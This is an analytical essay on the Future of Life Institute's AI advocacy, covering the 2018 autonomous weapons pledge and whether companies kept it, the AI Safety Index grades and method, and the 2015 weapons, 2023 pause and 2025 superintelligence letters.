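When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms barred using DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance. In 2018, after staff protested against the Pentagon's drone footage contract, Google published principles with a section on "applications we will not pursue", including weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Google deleted that section on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post explaining the change, which cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI for national security.

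The deletion did not breach the 2018 pledge. Google withdrew its own promise, which covered weapons in general, and that is different from building an autonomous weapon. But it does show that Hassabis's attitude changed. In 2018 he signed a text that made stigmatising an arms race a high priority, and seven years later he helped explain why his employer no longer ruled weapons out.

Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April. The same day, more than 600 employees delivered a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. According to Tom's Hardware, they argued that refusing was the only way to prevent misuse of Google's AI. Google says it still holds that nobody should use AI for autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". This is weaker than the pledge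 because somebody has to decide what oversight is appropriate, and the public can't check that decision in a classified system. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DeepMind is now supporting autonomous weapons.

One piece of evidence points the other way. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for groups of unmanned vehicles (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Google's entry advanced, but on 11 February the company told the government that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of resources, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it preferred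 "initiatives where our models are most effective" (repeated in BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*).

If the ethics review was the real reason, a company whose AI division had signed the pledge turned down the kind of work the pledge was meant to prevent. But nothing in the reporting connects the review to the pledge. Google's staff had been protesting against military work since before the pledge existed, and their protests are a likelier cause.

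### Musk's companies

Musk comes closest to breaching a pledge. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter, SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered the Pentagon's drone contest. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that the contest runs for six months in five phases, and that the later ones cover finding targets and finally engaging them. SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working on the whole project. OpenAI, which takes part through a partner, has limited its contribution to functions such as voice control and ruled out target selection and weapons integration.

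Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* quoted the pledge and noted that Musk had signed it. Reputational pressure is supposed to work this way, and in this case it produced an awkward headline.

Whether Musk broke his pledge depends on the missing definition of an autonomous weapon. It matters whether a person picks each target or only describes what to attack, as with the drones in *Slaughterbots*. The contest extends to target engagement, so it could produce either kind of weapon. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they wanted generative AI only to translate commands, not to control the drones' behaviour, so the question was also unsettled inside the Pentagon. Musk's companies were competing for a prize and had not delivered a weapon, but the pledge also covers taking part in development.

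xAI's other military work is less ambiguous. It won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and in December agreed to put its Grok models within reach of about three million military and civilian personnel. None of this is an autonomous weapon, and a signer could do it all without breaking the text.

### Signers who kept the promise

It is hard to find signers who can be shown to have kept the promise when it meant giving something up. Most were academics like Russell, who had no wish to build weapons and gave up nothing by signing. Companies are a better test. Clearpath makes machines that an army could use, and its founder, Ryan Gariepy, called the spread of autonomous weapons "a clear and present danger" in 2018. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) records that Lucid went further than the pledge and promised to keep all its AI out of weaponry. But a company can turn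 down a contract without any public record, and nobody has to report to FLI. Broken promises are therefore much easier to find than kept ones, and the well-known cases probably make the pledge look worse than it was.

On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018, refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed any lawful use of the company's models. He insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had done so to an American firm, and ordered commanders to remove the company's products within 180 days, and Anthropic sued.

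Anthropic's limit on weapons was a contract term that the customer wanted removed, so anyone could see when the company held to it and what it lost by doing so. The limit is also narrower than the 2018 pledge, whose signers said that no machine should ever make the decision to kill. Anthropic objects that today's systems are not reliable enough, which leaves room for better ones. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that the company submitted its own proposal to the drone swarm contest during the negotiations.

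By then Tegmark had lost some of his 2018 enthusiasm for voluntary action. On 27 February, in an FLI statement on the dispute, he said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write the limits into law.

### The AI Safety Index

Campaigners on frontier AI don't need to draft a pledge, because the companies have already made promises. Most of the leading companies publish a safety framework, in which they name dangerous capabilities and explain what they will do if a model reaches them. Several once promised to pause development in some circumstances. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies mean these promises, or how one company compares with another.

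FLI publishes the AI Safety Index to answer such questions. The two-page summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure", to offset the commercial pressure to put profit before safety. The first edition, in late 2024, covered six companies. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine and has 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment (6 indicators):** tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check them.
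- **Current harms (9):** scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks (4):** how well the company identifies, measures and treats risks, and who is responsible.
- **Existential safety (4):** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability (4):** legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
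- **Information sharing (10):** what the company publishes, which voluntary codes it has joined, and how it lobbies.

FLI's staff gather the evidence, and outside reviewers grade the companies. For the latest edition, the staff collected public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey, mostly about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as their whistleblowing rules. Seven reviewers received all this evidence in grading sheets. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains they knew, against a fixed standard rather than on a curve, and decided how much each indicator should count. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains into one score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

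| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
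| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Compared with December 2025, Meta's overall grade rose and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

The written findings are more informative than the letter grades. No company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much an AI helps people do something dangerous. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise it.

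The reviewers were harshest about promises to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", since every other company could now cite the leader's example.

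### Military use in the Index

The Summer 2026 edition was the first with an indicator on the military use of AI, which connects FLI's two campaigns. The reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link between its model and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person made the final decision. Anthropic still got a B- for current harms, the best grade in that domain. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) focuses on this contradiction.

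Amodei's defence would also work under the 2018 pledge, whose text does not cover a system that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

FLI could have used the Index to monitor the pledge. Its entry for Google DeepMind lists military commitments and contracts year by year from 2014 to 2026 but leaves out DeepMind's signature on the pledge. The xAI entry doesn't mention Musk's signature. Neither entry includes the drone swarm contest, although Bloomberg had reported well before the June evidence cutoff that Musk's companies had entered and Google had withdrawn. These omissions are odd for an organisation that has campaigned on autonomous weapons since 2015.

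### Weaknesses of the method

FLI acknowledges several limitations of its AI Safety Index. Companies control what they disclose, so a low grade may reflect bad practice or only secrecy, and FLI has to assume that official reports are truthful. The benchmarks miss many real harms. Chinese companies work under binding rules and publish fewer voluntary promises than American ones, which makes them look worse on an index that rewards publication. FLI now gives the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to correct for this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

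The letter grades also depend on FLI's choice to round scores down, which few readers will notice. Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C+ although it is almost a B-, which stands at 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 appears as an F although it is almost a D-. If FLI rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would get a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would each get a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Two of the edition's most quoted findings, that no company beat a C+ and that one company each from America, China and Europe failed, would no longer hold. The ranking would stay the same, which makes it the more reliable result. The full report is also inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, giving a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

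FLI calls the panel independent and says it chose people without conflicts of interest. The reviewers may well be independent of the companies, but some are close to FLI. Russell conceived *Slaughterbots* and has written with FLI's leaders. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, the youth group that published a joint letter with FLI in 2023. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether these reviewers graded differently from the rest or how much the panel disagreed.

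Two of the ten indicators on information sharing also measure how companies treat FLI itself. One records whether a company answered FLI's survey, and the other whether it endorsed FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence. Answering the survey is a fair test of openness, but the endorsement measures agreement with FLI's politics, and a company with excellent safety practices could still refuse to sign. Because the reviewers set their own weights, outsiders can't tell how much refusing to sign affected any company's score.

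Some of the evidence is also presented carelessly. The main text describes xAI as committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", but according to FLI's own grading sheet, the phrase came from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

### Whether the grades change anything

The Index attracts press coverage. Axios covered the July 2026 edition in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and Digital Journal ran an AFP story about it, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer covered the previous edition in *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). Rankings suit reporters because they show who did best and worst, and FLI can produce a new one about every six months.

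The clearest effect on companies' conduct is that they answer the survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced for FLI that five leading companies had taken part for the first time and called it a win for transparency. The win is modest but real, because some answers concern rules the companies had never published. In 2026 five companies answered again: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. xAI, which had answered in December, did not, nor did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. All but one of the companies that ignored the survey received an F. Reputational pressure seems to work best on companies that already care about a reputation for safety.

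Changes in safety practice are harder to credit to FLI. Meta is the most promising case. It climbed from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework and running more evaluations, but the reviewers linked its change of attitude to new leadership. Five companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and the threat of fines is a stronger motive than a bad grade. FLI's list of each company's progress does not attribute any item to an earlier grade.

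Anthropic's case is the least encouraging. It received a C+ in the December 2025 Index, then gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, which reviewers considered among the worst developments of the year. In July 2026 it still ranked first with a C+. Because the Index averages 37 indicators into a single grade, a company can abandon its most important promise and make up the loss on other indicators.

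## Open letters from experts: the 2015 weapons letter and the 2023 pause letter

Signing an open letter is a smaller commitment than signing FLI's 2018 pledge, because the pledge's signers made a promise about their own work, while a letter's signers only ask someone else to act. Two of FLI's letters have had by far the most publicity. In July 2015, AI researchers asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In March 2023, FLI asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months, and thousands of people signed within days. No company stopped, but politicians took up the subject within weeks, and FLI has claimed much of the credit for that.

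### The 2015 weapons letter

The weapons letter came out on 28 July 2015 at the opening of the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires. FLI launched its pledge at the same conference series three years later. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, handled the press, while FLI hosted the text and checked the signatures. The date also suited the diplomats' calendar, as states had discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva that April. According to Communications of the ACM (2015), Walsh wanted to "help move the UN talks along".

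The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) focuses on the risk of an arms race rather than the usual debate over whether robots would spare soldiers' lives or make wars easier to start. It argues that if one major military power pushes ahead, the others will almost inevitably follow. Autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare raw materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them cheaply. Some would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords.

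This argument appeals to self-interest, since a country that leads the race for a few years will later face enemies with the same weapons. But because the weapons are cheap, a ban is also harder to enforce, and the 2015 letter does not discuss enforcement. It relies on precedent, noting that chemists and biologists had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons and that physicists had supported the ban on blinding lasers.

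The signers asked for a ban only on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control", excluding cruise missiles and drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The launch article in The Conversation (2015) adds that armies could keep using any defensive technology. These exclusions made the letter easier to sign, because a researcher who approved of missile defence had no reason to refuse. They also left a gap, because nobody defined "offensive" and an armed quadcopter that guards a base can also attack a village.

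More than a thousand AI experts had signed the letter by its launch. Future Timeline's *Autonomous weapons* (2015) also lists Musk, Hassabis, Stephen Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signers. By mid-January 2016, Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people, so experts made up about 15 per cent of the total. Their signatures mattered most because an army that wanted autonomous weapons would have to hire people like them. Tegmark told Vice's Motherboard that the people building the technology were saying they wanted nothing to do with this use of it.

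The researchers also wanted to protect their own field, because they feared that AI weapons would set off a public backlash against AI in general. Russell repeated this concern to GBH (2015) and said that a treaty was already in the works at the UN. That was optimistic, since states had only begun to discuss the weapons. The Guardian and the New York Times covered the letter.

### What FLI reused in 2023

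FLI's staff wrote the pause letter. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they consulted Russell, the heads of several AI organisations and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern neural networks. Everyone else first learned of the text when FLI asked them to sign it.

FLI again sought expert signatories for the 2023 pause letter. *Why They're Worried*, a paper by MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023), reports that FLI approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before the letter was published. Musk and Wozniak signed, as they had in 2015. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 names at the launch, including the chief executives of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture.

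FLI warned in 2015 that armies might start an AI arms race, and in 2023 it said companies were already in an "out-of-control race". A company that wants to slow down might lose its lead if it does so alone, so FLI proposed that all of them stop together. Tegmark calls the pressure to keep racing Moloch, after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

FLI timed its pause letter to follow OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It dated the letter 22 March and made it public about a week later. Fortune (2023) described the letter as a response to the new model.

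In 2015, the researchers who signed were refusing to do work that armies would need them for. FLI could not use that leverage again in 2023, because most of the signers had no part in training the largest models. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports that some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI, the company with the most to lose.

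### The demand, clause by clause

Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asks all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It also says who should join the pause, how to use the time and who should step in if labs refuse.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, told Analytics India Magazine that a six-month pause was neither realistic nor sufficient, and that the figure was there "for concreteness, to get the discussion going". FLI conceded in its FAQ that the work it wanted done would take longer than six months, and also wrote that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Both claims are plausible, but together they make the pause look symbolic, because a pause short enough to keep the leaders ahead was also too short to finish the work, and the letter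 has no provision for what happens afterward.

The letter called for labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking that companies followed them. Systems that met these protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The footnote offered as precedent cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which ask only that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". FLI's wording is much stricter because it allows a developer almost no risk. FLI also argued that nobody could understand or reliably control the newest models, so no company could have passed its test by September.

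The pause had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". FLI needed this clause because, by its own account of the race, a company will stop only if it can see that its rivals have stopped too. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies didn't trust one another to keep to it. But FLI did not say who would inspect the labs or what the inspectors would look for. Tegmark gave part of an answer six months later in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said that training large models takes enormous halls of specialised chips, which draw megawatts and are visible from space, and that governments could make chip makers identify their big customers. Inspectors could find a data centre this way, though they would still have to get inside to learn what it was training.

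The pause letter called on governments to "institute a moratorium" if the companies did not agree quickly. FLI gave no deadline and did not specify which government should act or under what law. No government acted on the request. The letter also listed seven longer-term measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for AI-made content and liability for harm. These were much closer to what lawmakers would consider, but the pause got nearly all the publicity.

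To show that a pause was possible, FLI cited human cloning, eugenics and other work that societies had restricted. Its FAQ added the 1975 Asilomar conference, which followed a halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments. This is its best example, but the comparison fails because the biologists halted their own experiments, while FLI was asking others to stop.

### A threshold without a measure

The 2023 letter set its threshold at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but no agreed scale of power existed. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, made this objection within days, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Tests of ability would not have helped much, because the letter was about which models to train, and a developer can test a model only once it exists. A workable rule needs a quantity that a company knows before training.

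In its FAQ on the 2023 pause letter, FLI proposed measuring training runs by their total computation, meaning the number of additions and multiplications needed to train the model. A company decides how many chips to use and for how long before training starts, so it knows the rough total in advance, and outsiders can estimate it from the size of the data centre. FLI wrote that a pause could apply to runs above "some threshold" but suggested no number. It would have struggled to set the threshold at GPT-4's level, because OpenAI had kept that model's total secret. The research group Epoch AI later estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

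Governments soon set their own computing thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26, and a California law passed in 2025 uses the same figure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took twice as many operations as the European threshold, but under Biden's order a company could have used almost five times as many as GPT-4 before it had to report.

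FLI asked for a pause, but under these rules a developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties such as testing or reporting and can keep training. FLI also did not originate the idea of counting computation. The pause letter quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increased the computation they used.

Tegmark pointed out a flaw in the measure when he told Albergotti that engineers would eventually match GPT-4 with vastly less hardware, citing the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. As software improves, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit on computation gradually allows stronger systems.

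### False signatures

The launch of the pause letter went badly. FLI had given it to journalists under embargo, but someone shared it on social media too early and pranksters began adding names. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, near the top of the list. Altman's name was the more misleading because he seemed to be calling on his own company to stop. Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. Vice reports that pranksters also impersonated China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

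FLI stopped displaying new names and put up a notice citing "high demand". In its FAQ of 31 March, it said more frankly that people had maliciously added false signatures. Even then, FLI vouched specifically for the names at the top of the list. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of it, which was harsh but understandable because the letter's influence depended on who had signed it.

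The final number of signatures is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec wrote in mid-2023 that the letter had gained over 50,000 in under two months, but FLI's page lists 31,810. The larger figure may include submissions that FLI never verified, so the smaller one is safer to use.

### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know whether the early signers believed in what they had signed. They emailed 143 people, mostly the first hundred signers with public addresses and others connected with MIT. Thirty-seven replied, and the two students interviewed 21 people. They wrote the study for a university course and acknowledged that the sample was small and biased. But the interviewees read and approved the passages about themselves, so at least the quotations are reliable.

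Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signer had not read all of it. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter. They worried more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few companies. All the participants thought AI development was moving too fast, and they signed to say so publicly.

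The signatories had different audiences in mind. Some wanted to help developers, because a company that wanted to be careful could cite the letter as a reason. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it had given companies "some cover" and might already have slowed them a little, though he said nobody could know. Others wanted to alert regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Many hoped the public would pay attention.

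The pause letter's 31,810 signatures are good evidence that many people, including a fair number of experts, were alarmed by the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence that they supported the pause. FLI largely accepted this in its FAQ, where it wrote that the signers did not agree with the letter "a hundred percent".

### Objections and replies

The most damaging criticism came from people FLI had cited as support. The letter's first footnote refers to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. The four responded with a joint statement. In the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agree with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, but find them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". *Statement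 from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the summary published by Gebru's organisation, the DAIR Institute, blames the people and companies now deploying AI and asks regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

Tegmark replied that a citation only means that the cited people endorse one sentence. This defence fails even by that standard, because Bender objected to the claim in that sentence, that extensive research has shown the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". She wrote that the harms in her paper had "never been about 'too powerful AI'".

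FLI had a better answer on present harms. It wrote in the FAQ that discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers also deserved attention, that work on one danger did not exclude work on the other, and that it had supported the EU AI Act and other measures against such harms. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews partly support this, since many signers cared most about those same harms. But Gebru also pointed out that a pause on systems stronger than GPT-4 did nothing about GPT-4. FLI's reply does not answer that objection, and FLI confirmed in the FAQ that the pause would not have affected products already on the market.

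Other critics thought FLI had the technology wrong. A language-model researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray he had not signed because the real danger lay in models that seem more reliable than they are. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned that exaggerated fears would lead companies to lock down their models, making it harder for outsiders to find security flaws. FLI responded to the charge of hype by saying that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. FLI has been closer to right than these critics about the direction of the technology, because later models can do far more than GPT-4 could. Narayanan's warning about closed models does not depend on whether FLI's forecast is right.

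Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios for *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that the tactic had damaged FLI's credibility with AI developers, whom it would need to achieve anything. He accused FLI of "virtue signaling", as if only the signers cared about humanity. Hoffman had a commercial interest in continuing AI development, but the credibility problem was real. Musk's signature made it worse because critics suspected him of trying to hold back a competitor, and in July 2023 he announced his own AI company, xAI. Tegmark called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

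FLI's main reply to developers was that it was on their side, and its FAQ argued that the companies would like a pause but felt unable to take one. Hoffman's forecast is hard to test, but the damage does not seem to have been permanent, since five leading companies now answer the survey for FLI's AI Safety Index.

Many people asked what would happen if American companies paused and others did not. Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, told the university's news service that nobody could enforce a moratorium worldwide (TUM 2023). FLI answered that the pause would affect only the largest training runs and was too short for anyone to catch up. Tegmark called the problem of China "overhyped". He argued that the Communist Party had already restrained Chinese technology companies more than the United States had restrained American ones, because the Party feared that a company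 might build something able to overthrow it.

Aguirre argued that governments can slow AI down if they want to, citing the official approval Chinese companies needed before they released a chatbot. That shows a government can delay a product, but the letter was about training, which a company can do in secret, so Gasser's doubt about training still holds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, by contrast criticised the letter for asking too little. In Time magazine he called for an indefinite halt, arguing that researchers might need decades to make such systems safe. FLI did not answer him directly in the FAQ, but its 2025 statement on superintelligence has no time limit either.

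### Six months later

No lab announced a pause. The closest any came was in May, when Altman told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a collection posted on a web forum, includes the remark. It appeared to meet much of FLI's request, but Altman was describing his company's schedule and made no commitment. Outsiders could not check his statement, and the letter covered any system stronger than GPT-4, not only one called GPT-5.

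In September 2023 Tegmark told Albergotti that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious about AI and afraid of sounding like Luddites.

Tegmark's account is probably honest, though suspicion is reasonable because campaigners who fail often claim afterwards that they wanted something else. FLI wrote on 31 March that its proposal could help to "channel the political will" for slower reforms, and the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec questioned in April and May said that they expected no pause. But his account means that FLI publicly demanded something its president did not expect to get, and readers who took the letter literally could fairly conclude that it had failed.

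### Whether the letter changed the agenda

If the aim was to start a conversation, success means that politicians discussed the risks of advanced AI sooner or more seriously because of the pause letter. They did discuss them more in 2023, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 two weeks before the letter. Either product might have prompted the same debate on its own.

The best evidence of the pause letter's influence comes from Brussels. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published an open letter in which they "took note of" FLI's letter and called for rules on general-purpose AI (European Parliament, 2023). They had no reason to flatter FLI, and according to Fox News they rejected its "more alarmist statements". Dragoș Tudorache, one of the twelve, called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another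 signal" that the issue needed serious political attention (DP Tribune). His comments suggest that FLI's letter made a modest contribution. The members wrote that the arrival of powerful AI, and the public's access to it, had made them reflect on their work.

The letter's link to the American hearings is weaker. Tegmark told Albergotti that after the letter "you started getting hearings in the Senate". *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, dates the best-known hearing to 16 May, seven weeks after the letter. One of the three witnesses was Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had signed the letter, but Altman drew the most attention. He had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before, and several told CNBC that he had impressed them. Senators would very likely have wanted to question the maker of ChatGPT even without the letter.

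FLI also lists the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The twelve European lawmakers had called for a global summit in April, right after they discussed FLI's letter. Ian Hogarth, who signed the letter, later chaired the British government's taskforce on advanced AI models. Neither connection establishes why the British prime minister decided to hold a summit. Other people were also pressing for action on AI risk by then, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence Statement on AI Risk in May.

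Some governments acted on AI for reasons unrelated to the letter. In the same week, at the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds.

FLI contributed a yes-or-no question, whether the companies should pause, which was easier to argue about than the risks of AI in general. Pollsters took it up, and by September Tegmark could cite a survey in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor who signed the letter, told Analytics India Magazine that the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable ideas, seemed to have shifted to include the harms of AI. People were probably ready to talk about AI in the spring of 2023 because of ChatGPT, but the letter helps explain why so many of them talked about slowing it down.

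FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and lists later events: a stronger draft of the EU law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and opinion polls showing public concern. The list's only evidence that the letter caused these events is that they came after it. To its credit, FLI printed a dissent on the same page, in which Marcus wrote that the six months had brought "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", with no new laws.

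Axios was less positive the same week, writing that FLI had failed to secure a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term because it had helped make deep fears about AI normal. The article also noted that Aguirre was now placing his hopes in the British summit, and called this "a subtle reframing" of the original goal.

The anniversary review in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) is more careful than the September one. Aguirre admits that the companies have not paused and "if anything they have sped up". He applauds Biden's executive order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, but he does not claim that the letter caused them. He is also unimpressed by companies that promise to pause once a model proves dangerous, writing that the time to brake is before the front wheels have gone over the cliff.

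Some of that progress did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. According to FLI's own Index, by July 2026 the leading American companies had weakened or dropped the conditional promises to pause that Aguirre had considered inadequate.

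## A one-sentence demand: the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, FLI published a 30-word demand for a prohibition, whereas the pause letter had first asked companies to stop voluntarily. The text sets no deadline and names no existing model. More than 700 people had signed by the launch, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and about 71,000 had signed by July 2026. The text was easy to sign because it was short, but it leaves out nearly everything a government would need to know to carry it out.

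### What the sentence covers

The signers want a ban on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must reach a "broad" consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the project must have "strong public buy-in". The prohibition has no end date, so it could end within a year or last for ever. The six-month pause proposed in the pause letter would have expired whether or not anyone had made AI safer.

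The ban would cover building superintelligence as well as selling it, because a system that can outwit its makers might do harm before release. A company could not build one in a closed laboratory and then apply for permission to release it.

The scope of the ban depends on how superintelligence is defined. The Future of Life Institute's statement defines it as outperforming all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch release, lowers the threshold to "most cognitive tasks". The release went out with the statement in October 2025, though FLI's website now dates it March 2026. An AI that outperformed all humans on two-thirds of cognitive tasks would meet the release's definition but not the statement's. Bloomberg wrote of AI "vastly more capable than humans", and Nolan (2025),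 in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, wrote of technology that could exceed the intelligence "of all of humanity", a much higher threshold than outperforming any one person.

Even with a single agreed definition of superintelligence, a developer couldn't be sure in advance which training run would meet it. FLI's 2023 threshold had the same problem. FLI does not specify how far short of that point a developer should stop.

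The statement also does not name anyone to decide when scientists agree. A survey of AI researchers would include many people whose employers want to build superintelligence, and "broad" might mean 60 per cent or 95. One candidate is the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Aguirre noted in September 2026 that the panel had just warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

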